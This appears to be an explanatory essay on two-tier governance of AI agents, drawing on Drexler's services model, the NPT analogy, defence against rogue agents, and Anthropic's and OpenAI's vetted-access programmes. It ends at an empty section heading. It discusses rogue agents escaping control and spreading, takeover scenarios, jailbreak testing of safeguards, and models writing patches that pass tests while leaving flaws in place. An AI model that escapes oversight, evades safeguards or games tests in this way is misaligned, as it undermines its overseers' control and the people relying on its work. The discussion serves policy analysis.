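# Two-tier regimes for AI agents: trusted enforcers keep them, everyone else is denied them

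## What a two-tier regime for AI agents is

A two-tier regime for AI agents is a set of rules that would let a few named parties run powerful autonomous AI systems and forbid everyone else from doing so. Supporters argue that somebody will eventually try to build a dangerous autonomous system, and that the world needs trusted parties strong enough to stop it. People outside the trusted group would still have AI, but only as tools that do a set job and then stop. The usual model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which five states keep nuclear weapons and the other members renounce them.

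### Agents and services

The regime depends on a distinction between AI services and AI agents. A service performs a bounded task with bounded time and resources, then stops. An agent pursues goals over many steps and acts in the world with little human direction.

Suppose a company learns that its billing software has a security hole. An engineer could give an AI service the faulty code and describe the problem. The service returns a corrected version with test results, and the job ends there. The engineer reads the change, decides whether to install it, and requests another job if something else breaks.

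The company could instead give an agent a standing instruction to keep its systems secure and the passwords to do so. The agent scans the network, finds the hole without help, decides it matters more than the others it has found, writes the fix, installs it on live servers overnight and watches for trouble. If the fix cuts the connection to a supplier, the agent might decide on its own to log in to the supplier's system and change a setting there.

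Both versions could run on the same model. They differ in who picks the next task, what the system can access, and when it has to stop. The example also shows why these agents attract defenders and frighten everyone else, because a system with standing permission to find and fix vulnerabilities has most of what it would need to exploit them.

Much of this vocabulary comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he used machine translation as a clear example of a service that is not an agent. A translation system turns one text into another, and it could contain all knowledge of history and chemistry without planning anything. A self-driving car does plan and act, so Drexler counted it as an agent, though one that provides a bounded service. He admitted that people in the field have "no sharp definition" of an agent. A rule against every agent would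 therefore cover many ordinary machines. Proposals for a two-tier regime aim at powerful agents, meaning those with broad goals, long running times and the ability to do serious damage, and somebody has to decide which agents count as powerful.

### Why a world of services still fears a rogue agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a much longer report with the same title as the talk, describes a model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which general AI capability comes from many services and no single agent needs all of it. One service translates, another designs aircraft parts, another tests software, and some build new services. Drexler argues that AI research is a collection of technical tasks that AI can take over one at a time, so AI can speed up its own development without any system that rewrites itself or has ambitions in the world. People could then get, piece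 by piece, what they had hoped to get from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Drexler's opponents usually pictured as one very capable agent.

A pool of services that can build almost anything on request can also build an agent. Drexler accepted that services would make AGI easier to build, and that because so many people want to build it, somebody probably will "unless actively prevented". Drexler also held that such agents would add little practical value in a world that already had good services. This is only partly reassuring, because one builder is enough, and that builder may care more about money, fame or doing harm than about practical value. Drexler's own hard case was a highly adaptive agent that somebody releases to make as much money as possible. Linked services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

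A "rogue agent" is any powerful agent that acts outside the control of an authorised holder or was built in breach of the rules. Drexler expected well-prepared security services to contain such agents. Supporters of a two-tier regime doubt that these services would be enough, and want some parties to keep their own agents.

### The four parts of the regime

In a two-tier regime for AI agents, an enforcer tier may keep powerful agents on the ground that it protects everyone from rogue ones. All other states, firms and people may use services but may not hold powerful agents or, in many designs, the equipment for making them. The duty to protect everyone supposedly justifies the enforcers' privilege. Without that duty the regime would be an ordinary monopoly, and enforcers who neglected it would lose their claim to the privilege, even if nobody could take their agents away.

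Proposals differ most over who the holders should be. States are the obvious candidates, because they already claim the right to use force and can sign treaties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" among states, which would restrict non-participants' access to the most advanced AI chips. The agreement would cover chips but not agents, and a state could escape the restriction by joining. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+" that would let advanced AI spread to a limited number of holders, with norms on its use and a scheme for sharing the benefits.

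Firms can become holders without any treaty. A company that trains a powerful model has it from the start, and can restrict it to internal deployment (use only inside the company) or vetted access (use only by organisations that the company or a government has approved). Firms also answer to the governments of the countries where they operate, so an enforcer tier made up of firms may in effect be a tier of one or two states.

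The remaining possibility is an international body with a monopoly, an idea older than the NPT. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes two American proposals from the first years after the Second World War, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan. Nations would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international organisation, which would have controlled the raw materials and carried out all dangerous nuclear activities itself. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, attribute the Soviet Union's refusal to a belief that the plan would cement American dominance. A monopoly of this kind puts every state in the excluded class, so on paper no state outranks another, but states then dispute who governs the body.

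### The nuclear model

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides states into two classes by date. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (in the place of the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China meet that test. Any other state that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since then. The division is hard to undo because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

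The bargain between the classes has three parts. The non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify this. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and states able to help them with it promise to do so. All parties, including the five, also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Members still argue about how much the peaceful technology is worth and whether the five have kept the promise on disarmament.

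| Part | NPT | Two-tier regime for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | Five states that tested a device before 1967 | Approved states, approved firms or an international body |
| Excluded parties | All other member states | All other states, firms and people |
| Thing denied | Nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives | Powerful agents, and often the chips for making them |
| Duty of the holders | Negotiate towards disarmament and help with peaceful technology | Stop rogue agents on everyone's behalf |

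The bottom row shows a difference that people often miss when they compare these regimes with the NPT. The treaty recognises that the five had the bomb by a certain date and commits them to negotiate towards giving it up, but it does not give them the job of policing other states. In an AI regime of the enforcer type, keeping the agents is itself the service that holders provide to everyone else. Such a regime has no natural end, because the danger of a rogue agent lasts as long as people know how to build one.

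### Where the parallel holds and where it fails

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the IAEA together "one of the clearest historical analogues" for governing advanced AI. Nuclear technology and AI both offer large peaceful benefits and could both cause catastrophe. In both cases, a few parties lead and would be asking many others to hold back. Both also have a physical bottleneck. Sastry and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, argue that computing hardware gives regulators a means of control that data and algorithms do not, because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. Several proposals therefore treat advanced chips roughly as the NPT treats enriched uranium and plutonium.

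The parallel with nuclear weapons is much weaker once a model exists. Every bomb needs scarce fissile material, whereas a trained model is a file that can be copied. If someone steals or leaks it, anyone who receives it and has enough hardware to run it becomes another holder. An AI regime would therefore have to guard the holders' own computers at least as closely as it watched the excluded parties. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, concede that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear counterpart. They add that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for an inspector to detect.

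The NPT could rely on binding states because governments took charge of nuclear weapons early on. Private companies develop most advanced AI, so a treaty among governments would reach them only through national law. A company might also understand what it had built better than its own government did.

AI agents also have far more civilian uses than nuclear weapons. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses little that its farms, hospitals or banks would have used, but the agent that patches a company's software could also run its logistics. Even a state with no military ambitions could therefore lose a lot by being denied agents, so the holders would have to offer it something worth more than help with nuclear power stations.

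Finally, no agreed moment marks the arrival of an agent. The NPT could sort states by date because a nuclear explosion happens at a definite time. Drexler found "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. In the patching example, an engineer could turn the service into something close to an agent in an afternoon by running it in a loop, giving it the passwords and removing the step where a person approves the change. An inspector who visited the next day would find the same model on the same machines. Treaty drafters could choose measurable stand-ins, such as how many hours an AI runs unsupervised or the range of systems it may alter. But these thresholds would be points on a continuum, and parties just below each one would have good reason to stay there and keep improving their systems.

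### The case against the nuclear framework

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the policy researchers Horowitz and Kahn argue that comparing AI to nuclear weapons does harm because the two differ in three ways. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear technology supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and its most important geopolitical use is in weapons. Second, AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that a few suppliers can keep from everybody else. Third, an AI system is useful in proportion to how well it performs, whereas having any nuclear weapon, even an old, crude one, changes how other states treat a country.

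A two-tier regime depends mainly on excludability. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", and a cartel works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They accept that chip production is concentrated, but they expect the concentration to fade. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the making of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Smugglers have already moved advanced chips into China in bulk, Chinese firms have strong reasons to catch up, and better algorithms get more out of weaker hardware. In their view, export controls can delay the spread of a technology but cannot prevent it permanently. If freely downloadable models that trail the leaders are good enough for most business and military purposes, a state has less need of the restricted chips. Horowitz and Kahn would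 put the effort into standards instead, along the lines of the International Civil Aviation Organization or the US Food and Drug Administration.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument is strongest against a non-proliferation regime for AI in general, and weaker against one limited to very powerful agents. They allow that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could give its creator a lasting lead and so bring back the sharp divide between those who have the technology and those who don't, though they call the idea "ambiguous and unproven". Supporters of an enforcer tier have something like superintelligence in mind, so the two sides are partly talking about different technologies when they disagree about whether AI's value is gradual. The point about copying and catching up applies to both technologies.

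Defenders of the comparison can reply that they borrow only the political structure, in which one class holds the technology, another abstains from it, and the two have a bargain. Nuclear history can show how states react to a permanent lower rank even if chips don't behave like uranium. Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history gives this reply some support, because many of the works use the comparison in ways that don't need the two technologies to be closely alike. Some take concepts from it, such as deterrence, and others take warnings or the courage to discuss radical proposals. Hatz adds that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

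The reply works for questions about fairness, membership and resentment, which are about how governments behave, but less well for questions about denial. The NPT's bargain could hold partly because fissile material is hard to make, and a promise to keep agents from everyone else is only as good as the means of doing so. The bargain also had political conditions. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both saw a gain in keeping the bomb from other states. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share some understanding of what stability would mean and what each would gain from restraint.

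## Whether defence against rogue agents requires agents

The enforcers' privilege depends on the claim that they need powerful agents to protect everyone else. If AI services could do the job, nobody would have to hold such agents, and one rule could cover every state and firm. The argument for an armed tier runs in five steps:

1. Someone will build a rogue agent despite the rules.
2. Some of its attacks will move faster than people directing services can respond.
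3. Only other agents can respond in time.
4. The defending agents are too dangerous to give to everyone.
5. A few trusted parties must therefore hold them.

Supporters of two-tier regimes have good evidence that somebody will attempt an attack and that attacks can be very fast, but much less evidence that only agents can respond.

### Someone will build one anyway

A ban on agents has to stop everyone who might build one, and it gets harder to enforce as building them gets cheaper. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and leave those below 10²² unmonitored. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to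 train now could be trained without monitoring in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as chips. *ai and cheap weapons* draws a comparison with cryptography, which governments once controlled as a strategic technology and which spread when the computing power to run it became very cheap.

It seems reasonable to plan for at least one rogue builder. How much harm that builder could do depends on what everyone else has by then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superpower" to mean an ability that far exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Drexler points out that an agent could be enormously capable by present standards and still have no superpower, if it appeared in a world that already had services of similar quality. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises a well-known takeover scenario on similar grounds, because the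 leading AI in it gains almost godlike power while everyone else's defences barely change.

### How fast attacks move

Attacks on computers are the easiest to time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine they entered to a second one, a 65% increase in speed over 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that data theft began within four minutes of entry in one of the company's cases.

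Criminal groups often specialise, with one breaking in and another using the access for ransomware. *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's incident investigators at Mandiant, found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). But much of the drop comes from better teamwork, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools while breaking in.

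The same investigations found that intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before they were detected, and 122 days in espionage cases. A defender who takes two weeks to notice an intruder has problems that a faster response won't fix. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, and does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused the breaches.

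Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks talk of "machine speed" is mostly marketing. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Hutchins (2026) notes that the SQL Slammer worm of 2003 doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. Language models are slow compared with ordinary code, and WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello".

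Hutchins is right that fast attacks are not new. But Slammer used a single exploit, so one patch was enough to protect a machine. A rogue agent could try something else when its first method failed, and many copies could share what they learned. In *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the security expert Yagub Rahimov warns that "swarms" of AI systems are turning attacks into coordinated operations that human-led defence may struggle to match, though he sees no need for panic. Mandiant's figures are weak evidence about how common adaptive attacks will become, because they describe 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. The timings do show that defences will fail against some attacks if a person has to approve every response.

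### Fast tactics and slow strategy

Drexler accepts this and would let AI control some actions directly. His 2019 report separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. In missile defence or high-frequency trading, people are too slow, and a side that refuses to automate may lose. In strategy, the stakes are higher, the criteria are less clear and there is usually more time. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, so people can use its ability and still make the choice themselves.

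Slow deliberation can still allow a fast response if it happens beforehand. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. People could likewise decide in advance what a computer defence should do and let machines carry it out. If something unforeseen happened, a leader could scan a short menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". Drexler expects that leaders would rarely need to change the whole strategy at superhuman speed, particularly if they had taken good AI advice beforehand.

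In *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise run by the American policy research institute RAND, participants played senior US officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. An automatic defence might have cut off infected machines before the officials met, but they would still have had to decide whom to hold responsible and how to respond.

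This scheme does contain agents of a sort. Drexler includes "stable, task-focused agents" among AI services, and a system that shoots down missiles by itself acts in the world. In Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, competing models draft plans, people choose among the plans with AI advice, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with fixed authority and resources. No part of the system needs an open-ended goal. The claim that only agents can respond in time is therefore true if an automatic interceptor counts as an agent, but nobody has shown that only the general agents with broad goals that an enforcer tier would hold can do so.

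### An illustrative ten-minute attack

In a hypothetical attack with made-up timings, a rogue agent gets into a hospital group's network with a stolen password. It moves to a second machine at minute 2, reaches the backup server at minute 5, deletes the backups at minute 7 and finishes encrypting the patient records at minute 10.

Suppose first that a person must approve each step of the defence. A monitoring service detects the strange login after 30 seconds and proposes disconnecting the machine. The analyst on duty needs three minutes to read an alert and approve the response, so the machine goes offline at 3:30, after the attacker has left it. The analyst then approves disconnecting the second machine at 6:30, when the attacker is already on the backup server. The third approval comes at 9:30, after the backups are gone, and the fourth comes at 12:30, too late to stop the encryption.

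Now suppose that the hospital has pre-authorised its services. A month earlier, the head of security approved a rule for any account that moves to a machine it has never used before: disconnect both machines, lock the account and make the backups read-only for an hour. The attacker triggers the rule at minute 2, and the attack is over ten seconds later. An analyst reviews the case at minute 15. On some nights, the rule will also lock a doctor out of a workstation for 15 minutes. The head of security had to exempt the hospital's software-update tool from the rule because it connects to new machines all day, so an attacker who takes over the tool can go wherever it goes.

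An autonomous agent could close that gap. Under a standing instruction to keep the hospital's systems safe, it notices that the update tool is sending out a package that no supplier issued, and switches the tool off at minute 3. Under the same instruction, it might also shut down the drug-dispensing system because it thinks that system looks infected. The agent needs passwords for almost every system, so an enforcer that lost control of it could also lose control of the hospital's systems.

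The rule works as well as the agent when somebody has foreseen the attacker's route, but only the agent can improvise against an unforeseen one. Drexler would reduce that advantage by having AI attackers look beforehand for weak points like the update tool. He would also let human-approved strategies allow "great flexibility under extraordinary circumstances". This weakens his case, because a service that detects an emergency for itself and then has wide discretion over a whole network is hard to tell from an agent.

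Some defences don't have to react at all. Kutscher recommends keeping backups in storage that nobody can alter, outside the company's main system of user accounts. The deletion at minute 7 would then fail even if no analyst responded, though the hospital would still lose time restoring its records. Hutchins argues more generally that existing defences can prevent even the fastest attacks imaginable, and that none of them require AI.

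Practice seems to be moving towards the automatic versions. Microsoft (2025) reports that defenders stopped a ransomware attack "with potential global impact" in under two minutes, and in a newer report it tells security organisations to prepare for attackers and defenders who both increasingly work at machine speed. By comparison, the technology chief of the security company Trellix urges teams to detect threats within 15 minutes (*AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn*, The Jerusalem Post), which would be five minutes too late in the hospital case.

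### When a rogue agent has already spread

Supporters of an armed tier have a better case once a rogue agent has copied itself around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers how the United States could respond alone and at short notice. One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, using the electromagnetic pulse to damage the electronics the AI runs on. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong enough pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings would weaken the effect, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. Another option is to shut down the internet, but it has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and a clever AI might route around the parts that were shut down.

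Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. One is a "hunter/killer AI" that would spread from system to system, find copies of the rogue and remove them. It would have to be good at breaking into computers, be strong enough to beat an adaptable opponent, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible, because restrictions on the hunter might make it lose to an unrestricted rogue.

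The defenders might make up for this with hardware. A rogue would have to steal its computing power one machine at a time, against resistance, while the hunter could have whole data centres to itself. If capability depends mainly on computing power, a restricted hunter might still win. Both possibilities are guesses, since nobody has tested a system like this against a real opponent. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue against fatalism in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, saying that even a superintelligence would have to operate within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. But the paper on rogue AI concludes that, without reliable tools for responding to one, prevention matters most.

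### Drexler's security services

Drexler would prepare most of the defence before any rogue agent appeared. AI systems would first hold a design competition, with a red team inventing attacks and a blue team inventing defences. Where it was uncertain how well an attack would work, the simulations would favour the attackers, but they would give the defenders far more resources. The aim would be to find out what the defenders need to win by a wide margin.

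Societies would then deploy the winning defences early, with more equipment than they were likely to need. Continuing surveillance would limit the physical capabilities of any untrusted party, and physical security measures would block threats within that limit. Drexler thinks this plan could work before anyone has solved the problem of giving AI agents the right goals, because an agent's goals wouldn't matter so long as it couldn't get the means to pursue them by force. On hacking, he notes that some practical operating systems already have mathematically proven security guarantees.

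Drexler calls this "only an abstract sketch", and it assumes that the defenders have enormous resources and a period of preparation that nobody opposes. Rival states may well oppose it, since each would see the other building powerful systems and have only the other's word that they were for defence. Drexler recognises this as the security dilemma, in which one side's defences look like a threat to the other. His 2024 essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* proposes that AI could help states design defensive systems and ways to verify them together. If rivals could confirm that a system was unable to attack, they would have less reason to stop its construction.

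### Technologies that favour attack

Scher and colleagues doubt that any defence would be enough. They expect AI to produce or speed up some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, that are cheap to attack with and almost impossible to defend against. They add that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but AI could learn to attack them before that work is finished. Superintelligence might also make new kinds of weapon possible, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

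The best reply draws on the surveillance in Drexler's design. Defenders who can't stop a weapon after its release may still be able to stop someone from making it. A person who wants to release an engineered virus needs genetic material, laboratory equipment and somewhere to work, and inspectors could look for all of these. So even if attacking with a finished weapon is much easier than defending against it, the attack could still fail because the attacker was stopped before finishing the weapon.

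That protection would be intrusive. Drexler concedes that crude security measures might require strong interventions or tight limits on people's physical resources, though he expects well-designed ones to be milder. The reply also does little about manipulation, which needs hardly any equipment, and it resolves the worry about timing only if the defenders have their protection in place first.

The objection also weakens the case for an armed tier. If no defence works after a virus is released, the enforcers' agents can't save anyone either. They might help find the laboratory before the release, but services could also search purchase records and sensor data, and people could then decide whether to raid it. Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe, which is an argument against privileged holders.

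### Whether a few must hold the defence

Some defensive tools are too dangerous to share. A hunter/killer AI has to break into other people's computers, so anyone who had one could use it as a weapon. A model that finds software flaws is also risky to hand out, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives one only to selected organisations. But the results of defensive work are usually safe to share. A company can keep the flaw-finding model to itself and give everyone the patch. *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* extends this idea to the extreme case, arguing that if society could reliably stop a superintelligence that was trying to do harm, even openly available AI would no longer threaten human existence. There would then be little reason for a privileged tier, although hardening on that scale is difficult.

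Falling training costs also make it harder to restrict powerful agents to a few holders. Each year more parties can afford such an agent, and the enforcers have to keep them from getting one.

Doing without general agents would not necessarily remove the upper tier. Drexler writes that security systems could have "arbitrarily large advantages in resources" for planning, intelligence and action, and his design depends on that advantage, which not everyone can have at once. Somebody must run the larger data centres, monitor what others can build and have the authority to intervene, and the others must accept this. A state that ran only bounded services, but had ten times its neighbours' computing power and inspectors in all their laboratories, would outrank them about as clearly as a state that owned an agent.

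A defender of the design could say that civilisation as a whole has the advantage over a rogue agent, because the world's combined AI capacity should far exceed that of any single system. Many states could then pool their AI services against the rogue and stay equal among themselves. This seems plausible when a small group or a single company built the rogue. If the suspected builder is a great power, the other states would have to outmatch it and exclude it from the pool, which would recreate the two tiers.

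Drexler wants the security services to be "impartial" but does not say who would run them. Section 32.6 of his report leaves open how to set and physically enforce security policies, how firmly to entrench a constitutional order, and how different systems of law could coexist. It also leaves open how to get from the present world to a secure one, which would require powerful, risk-averse actors to see enough common interest to act together.

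## Access tiers that AI developers already run

Two American companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), already decide who may use their most dangerous models. Each sells the public one version of its strongest AI and keeps a less restricted version for organisations it has checked. In June 2026 the US government intervened, and for 18 days it controlled who could use two of Anthropic's models. These arrangements don't stop another company from building a similar model, but they are the closest working example of an upper tier. They give some idea of how members of such a tier are chosen and how long it can delay wider access.

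### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It is a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at understanding and changing code. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes the company's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had turned the flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

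Anthropic offered the model through Project Glasswing, whose first members it chose. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides the company, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Each member then ran the model on its own code, through Anthropic or a cloud service from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Members rented the model, so Anthropic could cut them off. They paid $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they sent and $125 for each million they got back, though Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover the bills. When the model found a possible flaw, somebody had to confirm it, write a patch and get users to install it.

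In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many worked in fields poorly covered by the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations where an attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement does not specify. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them after the expansion, which is at most about one in a thousand of those expected to need them.

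### One model with two sets of safeguards

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model built on Mythos with safeguards that block or limit risky work. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how the company's staff, the US and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic still expected somebody to find one eventually.

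Anthropic has kept the two versions paired ever since. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The safeguards seem to take little capability away from ordinary users, since Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific computing and Mythos scored 75.3%. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to look for misuse. Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that in October the company merged Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers of access.

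The pairing changed what separates the tiers. In April, outsiders could not use Mythos Preview. Since June, anyone with an account has been able to send requests to the same underlying model that the vetted organisations use, with a filter meant to block its most dangerous abilities. Anyone who gets past the filter has the upper tier's access without approval, at least for that task.

### OpenAI's levels of access

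*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar scheme at OpenAI, with three levels of access, and gives an example of what each allows. An engineer who wants to check that a patch works asks for a program that exploits the published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a harmless scanner. For a vetted defender, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declines if the defender then asks it to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group that protects critical infrastructure, writes that attack too.

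OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to be much better at hacking. The top level therefore gave its members more permission but little extra ability. In return, they had to accept stronger identity checks, account security and monitoring.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two approved tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue. The table shows how OpenAI treated four of its models at the end of November 2026.

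| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Needs a separate approval |

Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into products for their customers. Even members of the Red tier face some refusals.

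### Many flaws found and few fixed

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers, and records the results in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the security company VulnCheck could count only 217 fixes seven months after the launch.

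VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares those fixes with 37,966 findings. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes, or almost 800 findings per fix. It had also marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service.

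The comparison with all 37,966 findings is harsh, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. Anthropic reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. But the share fixed is not much higher among the findings that Anthropic had made public. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes against 2,736 findings in the ledger in September, or about 7%. By November there were 217 fixes against 7,349 public findings, or about 3%.

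Cornelißen (2026) offers a better defence of the project in *Glasswing*, pointing out that the ledger covers only the open-source findings that Anthropic reports itself and omits whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their own products. Firms with paid engineers may be doing much better. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026 with help from Mythos Preview and other models, up from 31 a year earlier, according to tbreak's *OpenAI's new security AI is only for select cybersecurity teams*.

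AI can also write patches, but they need careful checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked the vetted-access versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without also changing how the program behaved. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The models may well do better on simpler flaws.

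These results complicate the idea that a few parties can hold a dangerous tool and share what it produces. Nobody can safely share a list of unfixed flaws, and so far Glasswing has found far more flaws in open-source software than have been patched. The people who fix these flaws are mostly outside the upper tier, and a stronger model in that tier finds more for them to fix.

### How long the head start lasted

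Anthropic held Mythos back to give defenders time before attackers had something similar. In June it expected many other companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, but its main rival had one in less than six.

In May, about a month after Glasswing began, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber performed roughly on par with Mythos in tests of cyberattacks. OpenAI published a more exact comparison on 26 June, 80 days after Glasswing's launch. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview under the same conditions through ExploitBench, a test of how well AI exploits software flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive and needed only about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI released it to the general public on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 93 days after Glasswing's launch.

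The first partners had about three months before the public could buy a model of similar ability from another company, although that model came with safeguards against misuse. The organisations that joined in June had about five weeks.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter more for this purpose because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them later, and users can remove their safeguards. There seems to be no like-for-like result showing when one of them caught up with Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and that China was getting closer to a competitor to Mythos. This suggests that the head start over open-weight models lasted at least the 12 weeks to the end of June. But the article names no test, and Opus 4.8 is weaker than Mythos.

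Anthropic also lists scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on a test called CyScenarioBench. These scores are not comparable because, as Anthropic notes, each laboratory's score comes from a different set of tasks.

Even by a generous estimate, the head start leaves little time for repairs. Most of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's ledger had no fix when GPT-5.6 went on general sale, and most still had none in November. A head start helps an organisation only to the extent that it can patch its software in that time.

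### Eighteen days in June

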